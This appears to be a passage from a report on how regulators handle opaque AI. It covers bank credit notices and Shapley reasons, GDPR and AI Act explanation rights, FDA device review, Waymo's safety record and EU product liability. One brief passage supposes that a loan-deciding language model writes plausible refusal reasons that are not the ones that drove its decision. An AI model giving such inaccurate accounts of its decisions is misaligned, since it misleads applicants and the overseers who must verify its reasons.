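SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank that can't interpret its credit model therefore doesn't automatically face supervisory action, but it may find it harder to defend itself if the model fails.

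### Generative AI and agents at banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so banks must choose their own controls for them. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) with the guidance. In it, the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

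*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions and risk tiers for reviewing banks' use of AI from their umbrella group in September.

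On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. It is meant mainly for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

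Explainability is one of nine factors that a bank may consider when assessing a system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm notes that the framework creates no new obligations for banks and does not change their existing legal duties, although opacity may make those duties harder to meet.

The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the OCC's AI framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. US law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing consumer credit, whatever technology they use, so a more useful reform might be to have examiners test whether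 those reasons are true.

### Canada's rules and the insurance supervisors

Guideline E-23, from Canada's federal supervisor OSFI, has a broader scope. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative AI. A Canadian insurer using the claims agent described earlier would therefore have to manage it as a model, while a US bank with a similar agent could decide how much of SR 26-2 to apply.

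In the US, the states supervise insurers. Their regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, and about half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI that affects consumers, with stricter controls where the risk to consumers is greater. When judging that risk, an insurer should consider how explainable the outcome is to the consumer, the possible harm and the extent of human involvement. Regulators can ask to see the related documents during an examination or investigation.

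### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. According to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress wanted applicants to learn the specific reason, such as having changed jobs too recently, rather than just that they did not meet the lender's standards.

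Lenders must also send this letter, called an adverse action notice, when they close an account or make its terms worse. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with banks, lists three purposes for the notice: discouraging discrimination, helping applicants find errors in their records, and teaching them what affects their credit.

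Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rules, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law therefore requires fidelity but sets no numerical test for it. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

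A lender also can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies. Its notice should cite "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it did not use.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. The bureau held that lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned lenders against relying on the sample reasons when these did not reflect the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, though Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's notice describing the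 withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, so a lender that sends false reasons still breaks the law. But lenders no longer have a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, and they may reasonably expect the bureau to pursue fewer such cases.

### How a bank turns a model's scores into a notice

Some lenders constrain their models so that staff can read the reasons for a decision directly from the model. Others use more complex models and post-hoc explanations. Early on, some companies trained a simple linear model to imitate the complex one and took their reasons from the imitation. FinRegLab advises against this because the imitation cannot accurately measure how much each feature mattered in the original.

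Lenders increasingly use Shapley values, the credits that SHAP calculates. FinRegLab works through an example in which the tool compares a refused applicant with a group of approved borrowers. Higher values mean that the feature did more to worsen the applicant's score:

| Feature | Applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 |
| Late payments on store cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 |
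| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 |
| Late payments on store cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 |
| Share of credit limit in use today | 101% | 0.10 |
| Average share in use, last six months | 99% | 0.10 |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 |

If the bank listed the top four features, its notice would give four versions of the same reason and omit the bankruptcy. It therefore groups related features and adds up their values, which is legitimate for Shapley values but not for every kind of score. The notice then gives these reasons:

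1. Too many recent late payments on credit cards (0.7)
2. Too much of the available credit in use (0.2)
3. Unsecured debt too high (0.1)
4. A recent bankruptcy (0.1)

The numbers would not appear in the letter.

The choice of groups affects what the applicant can do with the notice. If the late payments on the store card were a recording error, the applicant could spot it more easily in a notice that mentioned store cards. But more detail can also mislead. FinRegLab points out that someone who reads about late mortgage payments might pay the mortgage first and neglect other debts that matter just as much.

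The wording of a reason must also match the direction of the effect. Models often rate people who use very little of their available credit as riskier than those who use a moderate amount. "Credit use too high" would then be false for some refused applicants, even if the tool had correctly identified credit use as a reason. Lenders can write separate reasons for high and low use, or constrain the model so that predicted risk never falls as credit use rises, though the constraint may make the model less accurate.

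### Checking that the reasons are true

FinRegLab describes a test that replaces all the features behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. If the reason was true, the model's risk estimate should fall. In the example, the bank substitutes the record of someone with no late payments. The predicted risk falls, and late payments disappear from the list of reasons.

The fall in predicted risk is more convincing than the disappearance of the reason because it comes from the model itself. The reason would probably have disappeared anyway, since a Shapley tool gives a small attribution to a feature whose value is typical of the approved borrowers. The attribution for high card use also rises from 0.20 to 0.23 although the applicant's card use has not changed, which suggests that the model combines card use with late payments.

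The bank repeats the test for every reason and for a large sample of refused applicants. It can also swap in values from several good applicants each time and average the results. Still, a reason can pass the test because the swap lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, even if the bank lends only below 15%. The applicant could fix the first problem on the list, apply again and be refused again. US law allows this because it requires lenders to give the reasons for a refusal, but not to explain how to get approved.

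Notices can also help a bank meet its duty to supervisors. If one reason suddenly becomes much more common, the bank may be attracting different applicants or the model may be behaving differently, and a validator can investigate which.

### The choice of comparison group

The reasons a lender gives can depend on the comparison group, because Shapley values do. Official guidance lets lenders compare an applicant with everyone who applied or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and it also permits similar methods. Many lenders use all approved applicants as the comparison group, while some measure how far each factor fell below the best achievable result.

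The earlier loan scorecard with a pass mark of 50 shows how much this can matter. The refused applicant earned £40,000, owed £15,000 and had missed one payment. With invented averages for each group, the calculation is:

| | All applicants | Just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | £45,000 | £50,000 |
| Average debt | £10,000 | £44,000 |
| Average missed payments | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Average score** | **76** | **50** |
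| Effect of applicant's income | −10 | −20 |
| Effect of applicant's debt | −5 | +29 |
| Effect of applicant's missed payment | −16 | −14 |
| **Applicant's score** | **45** | **45** |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. When the comparison is with those who barely passed, the main reason is income, and the applicant's debt counts as an advantage. Both lists of reasons are correct, and this model is simple enough to check by hand. Reasons are harder to verify when a model is opaque, but even with a readable model the bank still has to decide which true reasons to give. It should therefore choose its comparison group before it sees the results and record the choice for its validators.

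### Reasons for refusing an insurance claim

US insurers have a related duty when a credit report leads them to refuse cover or charge more. They must tell the customer and name the agency that supplied the report, so that the customer can dispute any errors.

State laws commonly require insurers to explain the basis for refusing a claim, with reference to the policy and the facts. Because the claimant has a contract, a court can decide whether it covers a leak, for example, without knowing why the agent refused the claim. A loan applicant has no contract yet, so the lender's notice has to report what the lender actually considered.

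Suppose an adjuster's note caused the claims agent to refuse a claim, but the refusal letter cites the exclusion for gradual leaks. If the leak really was gradual, the letter may give an adequate legal basis for the refusal without describing its cause. The cause matters again if a regulator suspects that the insurer treats some groups of claimants worse than others. The insurer then has to show what influences its agent across many claims, and even well-argued letters don't show that.

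### The GDPR and two court rulings

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice has since ruled on who must provide this information and what it should contain.

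The first case began when a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get a full explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

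This ruling also makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by adding a nominal human reviewer. If loan officers almost always follow the score, the agency that produced it may still have to give the applicant an explanation.

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

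If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be more useful than a US notice. For the earlier applicant with high debt and a missed payment, SHAP gave the two problems equal credit, and a US notice could accurately list both as reasons. To explain how different data would have changed the result, the bank would also have to say that removing either problem alone would have secured the loan.

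A readable model makes compliance easier but does not guarantee it. A bank that disclosed its entire additive model to applicants as a table of 30 curves would explain very little to them.

### The AI Act's explanation duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. These categories would not cover the household claims agent.

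Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system, recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.
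- **Article 86** gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help applicants whom the GDPR does not, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the applicant has to ask the organisation that used the system. If that organisation bought the system, it will need enough information from the provider to answer.

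The Act originally required all three articles to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. Applicants therefore probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

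### What the rules exclude

None of these rules bans a model simply because people cannot interpret it. A lender can use boosted trees or a neural network if it validates the model, tests its explanation tool and sends applicants reasons that hold up under those tests. The lender is in a much weaker position if different runs of the tool give different principal reasons, or if the vendor won't provide enough information to derive any. The model's accuracy doesn't excuse either problem, because the lender must give the applicant true reasons even when the refusal was correct.

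The rules are hardest to meet for a lender that lets a language model decide on loans. SR 26-2 would not cover the model, but the lender would still have to send adverse action notices. The model could easily write four convincing reasons for a decision, but they might not be the reasons that led to it.

The lender could look for the real reasons with reruns, as the insurer did for its claims agent. But 30 runs of the original file and 30 for each of ten possible factors would come to 330 runs per refused applicant. A lender that refused 1,000 people a day would need 330,000 runs a day.

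Decisions would be easier to explain if the language model only extracted facts from bank statements, such as how often an applicant had paid rent late, and a scorecard made the decision. The reasons would come from the scorecard, and the applicant could check the number of late payments against the statements. The language model might still miscount them, but the notice would mention late rent, so the applicant would know what to dispute.

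## What do medicine, road transport and aviation accept in place of an explanation?

Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft rely on substitutes for an explanation, such as trials, records of use and limits on where a system may operate. A lender owes a refused applicant true reasons even if the refusal was correct, but these regulators are more concerned with whether a system hurts people. US medical and road regulators already allow systems whose workings nobody can follow, while European aviation regulators are still writing their rules.

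### Performance evidence for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological basis, but it does not ask makers for readable models. The draft is not yet final, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

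Under the draft, a maker would describe its model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. The design would then not be secret from the agency's reviewers, but a reviewer who could rebuild a neural network still might not know why it flagged a particular scan.

The agency therefore puts more weight on outcome testing. Makers should keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally collect it at different sites from the training data; at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. They should also report results separately by sex, age, disease severity and type of equipment. Such tests would probably have exposed the COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from, but they would probably miss a shortcut that works at every site.

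Doctors would get much of this evidence in the product's labelling, including the sources of the data, the error rates with confidence intervals and the known limitations. For example, a label might include a warning that the training data covered only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would then know to be cautious when the model outputs that diagnosis, even without knowing how the model works.

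Devices already on sale often have much less evidence behind them. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this does not require testing on new patients. Small losses in performance can also add up. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the last and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations.

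*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found published reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices it examined. Just 2% of those studies were randomised trials, and fewer than a third reported results by sex. A hospital therefore can't treat clearance as proof that a device has passed a demanding test.

### Updates and generative AI

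Retraining can change how a model behaves, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker sets out what it intends to change and how it will test the result (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the covered updates without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

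For example, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour detector on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. But using the detector on children instead of adults would probably need a new application.

Generative AI is harder to test because its possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to sample representatively. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing generative AI medical devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft guidance.

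An obvious weakness of the comparison with doctors is that examiners have long experience of what a doctor who passes an exam can be trusted to do. They have much less experience with language models, which may answer hard questions well and then fail on easy ones.

### Decision support that a doctor can check

US law does give makers one strong reason to explain their software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device at all, so it needs no FDA review. It must meet four conditions:

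1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out software that reads X-rays, however well its maker explains it. Only the fourth concerns explainability. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), recommends that makers disclose the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and give the doctor relevant information about the individual patient.

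One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and the patient's records. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published its overall performance. The software is still a device because it fails the fourth condition. The doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the data resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

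The FDA also considers how much time a doctor has. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid active FDA oversight. If it uses the same features to predict the risk for the next 24 hours, the agency intends to regulate it as a device. The model may be equally readable in both cases, but a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning in an emergency. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) confirms that sepsis alarms remain devices partly for this reason.

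This legal distinction rests on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will be able to reject a bad one. Most experiments on explanations give little support for that. The guidance also sets no test of whether an explanation matches how the model works, so a maker could name plausible variables that its model did not rely on. Lighter review might be justified for readable software because experts can check it thoroughly before release. It is riskier to waive review on the grounds that a busy doctor could, in principle, check each recommendation.

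### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can show whether an opaque system helps patients even if nobody knows how the system works. A recent example is a Swedish study of breast screening by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

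Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI caused no more false alarms among women without cancer.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the counts were small, at about 82 cancers against 93. A rough calculation puts the true effect between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse by this measure, but did not show that it was better.

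The rise in detection needs some care too. Researchers calculate it as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, found between screenings, with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. This gives detection rates of about 80% and 74%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably have been found later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the patient. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection rate to 78%.

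Even so, unlike a test on old scans, the trial measured what happened when radiologists worked with the software, including any tendency to trust it too much. A trial could also have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, because some of those patients would have gone home and become worse. Finding a fault that way harms people, so developers should look for such faults before a trial begins.

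### Safety cases for driverless cars

Nobody can randomly assign a city's traffic to human or computer drivers, so developers of driverless cars often use a safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs.

The authors start with a broad claim and divide it until each part can rest on evidence. In an invented example, the claim that a car will not drive into a closed road might depend on three others:

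- **The map includes planned closures.** The company compares its map with the highway agency's records every day.
- **The cameras recognise cones and barriers.** The system has passed tests on 10,000 recorded closures.
- **The car stops safely if the map and cameras disagree.** Engineers have checked this rule in the code and tried it on a track.

The second claim can be about an opaque neural network because the third provides protection if the network fails. An assessor can understand the rule for stopping even if nobody can understand the network. But the argument covers only anticipated hazards. If all 10,000 closures in the tests were on city streets, the tests would provide little evidence about a freeway where police cars were holding back traffic. The third claim would not help if the map and cameras both missed the closure.

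### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published much more evidence from actual use than most makers of opaque systems. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

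The comparison uses an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For the 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, or 47 fewer, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three is a small number, so the true average could be higher, but it is unlikely to be more than about nine. The cars' rate of these crashes was therefore very probably over 80% lower than the estimate for human drivers.

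Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. It reports crashes to federal authorities, so outsiders can check some of its figures. However, its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' safety advantage over a careful driver is presumably smaller.

Waymo combines the cities according to mileage, and a place with few miles has little effect on the result. In 2025 it left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because its cars had driven too little there (Waymo, 2025). By March 2026 Atlanta accounted for about 2% of the miles. Even if the cars had twice as many injury crashes as people did on 2% of their miles, they could still have 82% fewer overall, as long as they had 86% fewer on the rest:

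0.98 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 2 ≈ 0.18

(This assumes that people crash equally often in both settings.)

### The freeway closures

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to the same Fortune article. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

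Because nobody crashed, these incidents did not add to the count of injury crashes. The 82% figure would have been the same if ten times as many cars had driven into the closure without hitting anybody. The figure also provided little evidence about freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety data compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, where closures, speeds and escape routes are different.

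Like hospitals that share a diagnostic model, a fleet that runs the same software can repeat one mistake until somebody intervenes. California's ban was therefore a reasonable response, even to a company with an excellent average safety record. It applied only to the setting where the evidence was weak, so the cars could keep running where it was strong.

### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it does. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a Level 3 system is more autonomous. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It covers only Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was meant to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to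 Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA does expect explanations suited to the people who need them. A pilot needs a short, reliable message in time to act on it, such as a warning that a landing camera can't detect the runway because of the sun's glare. Engineers and accident investigators need much more detail, including recordings that let them reconstruct what the system did. Neither group necessarily needs to follow every calculation in the network.

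The other main requirement in the EASA concept paper behind the proposal is learning assurance. Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software to a written requirement and check that nothing is there without a reason. They can't do this for a neural network's parameters, because training sets those. Learning assurance instead applies the checks to the process that produced the network. For the landing camera, the steps might be:

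1. Define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as daylight, visibility above five kilometres and runways with standard markings. EASA calls this the operational design domain.
2. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions, including awkward combinations such as a low sun and a wet runway.
3. Test the trained network on separate data, and check that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the output.
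4. Repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer, since adapting a network to smaller hardware can change its results.

These steps make it less likely that the network has learned a shortcut, but they don't prove that it hasn't. EASA's guidance therefore also includes safety risk mitigation to deal with the remaining risk. For example, a designer might let the camera guide the aircraft only while a conventional radio system agrees with it. Mitigation was already part of the agency's first guidance, which Brat outlined for NASA in 2021 in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*.

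### Why aviation has moved more slowly

More than four years passed between that first guidance and EASA's formal proposal, partly because aviation's usual assurance method depends on tracing software to requirements. The agency had to develop an alternative before it could certify a network on similar terms. An aircraft can't stop in the air when its system's output is uncertain, whereas a car can often pull over.

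Field data are also less useful when the existing system is very safe. Radiologists in the Swedish trial missed about a quarter of cancers without AI, so researchers could measure an improvement with about 53,000 women in each group. Suppose airliners have one fatal accident in five million flights. An airline would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a new system was no worse. At 2,000 flights a day, that would take over 20 years.

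Rules for Levels 1 and 2 avoid part of this problem by keeping a pilot or controller involved. But pilots can follow bad advice, as the experiment on diversions to a congested airport suggested, so EASA can't treat a pilot's presence as proof of safety.

### What each substitute can detect

The substitutes for an explanation fail in different ways, so regulators often combine them:

| Substitute | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss |
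|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Harm or benefit from using the system, including people's reactions to it | Rare failures, and problems in later versions or other places |
| Field data | Differences in how often common harms occur in real use | Near misses, and poor results in settings with few cases |
| Restricted conditions of use | Use in settings that nobody has tested | Changes that neither the system nor its users recognise |
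| Backup system | Failures that the backup recognises in time | Failures that affect both systems |
| Monitoring | Changes in inputs or results after release | Small changes, and harms that take years to appear |
| Recall | Further harm from a known fault | Faults that nobody has found |

Monitoring illustrates why a combination is necessary. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year with AI could expect about 31 interval cancers at the rate in the Swedish trial. If an update raised the true rate by 20%, the hospital would expect about 37, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Some of the diagnoses might also not come for up to two years. Monitoring the inputs is faster, because software can detect a new scanner on its first day. But detecting the scanner doesn't show whether the AI reads its images less accurately.

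A backup is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. A radio landing system can catch a camera's mistake about the runway because glare doesn't affect radio signals, whereas the same glare might also make a second camera fail.

A company can issue a recall before a repair is ready. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026), Carscoops reported that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. When engineers know exactly why a system failed, they can restrict it narrowly, for instance by keeping cars away from one type of road closure. If they don't know, they may have to withdraw it from every freeway, including the many where it would have driven safely.

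## Who bears the loss when an unexplained system causes harm?

Trials, backups and recalls cannot prevent every injury, and when one occurs, the injured person bears the cost unless the law shifts it to someone else. They normally have to prove a claim in court to make the company that made or used the system pay. The company may then pass the cost to an insurer, unless its policy excludes AI.

### What an injured person has to prove

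In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product liability claim, even a careful maker can be liable, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective. In both kinds of claim, the injured person must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused damage.

Opacity makes a defect harder to prove because one mistake is not enough to establish it. A tumour detector that misses 10% of tumours will miss some even when it works as well as anyone could expect, so a patient has to show that something was wrong with the detector itself. To prove causation, the patient must show that the defect led to the output, through a process inside the model, and that the output led to the injury. Opacity hardly affects proof of damage, which usually comes from medical records or repair bills.

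Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Makers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure, and Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that this gap has long hindered legal claims involving sophisticated technology.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. A patient harmed by software that went on sale in 2025 will generally have to rely on the 1985 rules.

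Suppose a German hospital buys software, first sold in March 2027, that sorts breast scans. The software rates a patient's scan as low-risk, so only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist misses a tumour. Doctors find it a year later, and the patient needs chemotherapy.

The patient sues the maker and needs evidence to support the claim. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Testimony from an independent radiologist who can see the tumour on the first scan might be enough to show plausibility. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a printout of the network's parameters.

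Suppose the maker's tests showed that the software misses 6% of tumours on most scanners but 30% on the type this hospital uses, and the maker never warned hospitals. This is strong evidence of a defect, and obtaining it doesn't require explaining how the network works.

Causation is harder. Suppose the evidence supports these estimates:

- **The scanner problem caused the miss:** (30 − 6) ÷ 30 = 80%. The other misses would have happened on any scanner.
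- **Radiologists would have found the tumour if the software had flagged it:** 90%.
- **Earlier treatment would have avoided chemotherapy:** (90 − 30) ÷ 90 = 67%, if 90% of such patients need it after a year's delay and 30% need it without one.

Each step is likely, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 48%. Judges rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the calculation shows how a patient with a good case could fail to prove causation.

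The directive helps by requiring the court to presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The maker can still rebut the presumption. For example, it could convert the scan to match the older scanners' images and run the same version of the software on it. If the software still missed the tumour, the scanner problem probably wasn't the cause.

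### When the maker has no useful test results

If the maker never tested its software on different scanners, it has no such results to disclose, but the patient could still use other presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Breaching the AI Act could eventually count as breaking such a rule, but that law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

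The presumption most relevant to opaque systems applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The court must then presume whichever is too difficult to prove, or both, if the patient shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and makes clear that claimants need not explain how an AI system works.

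The patient still needs some evidence, such as similar misses at other hospitals. The directive doesn't define "likely", so courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough. The wording they apply may also differ between countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

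If the claim succeeds, a mistake by the radiologist does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. It is also liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. A hospital that develops diagnostic software for its own use counts as a manufacturer too.

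### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for lost money. A borrower wrongly refused a loan, or a homeowner whose claim an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses, must therefore rely on contract law, negligence or another national rule.

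A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of those claims easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people prove fault-based claims about AI, partly through a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But that act mainly sets duties and penalties for companies, and gives injured people no general right to compensation.

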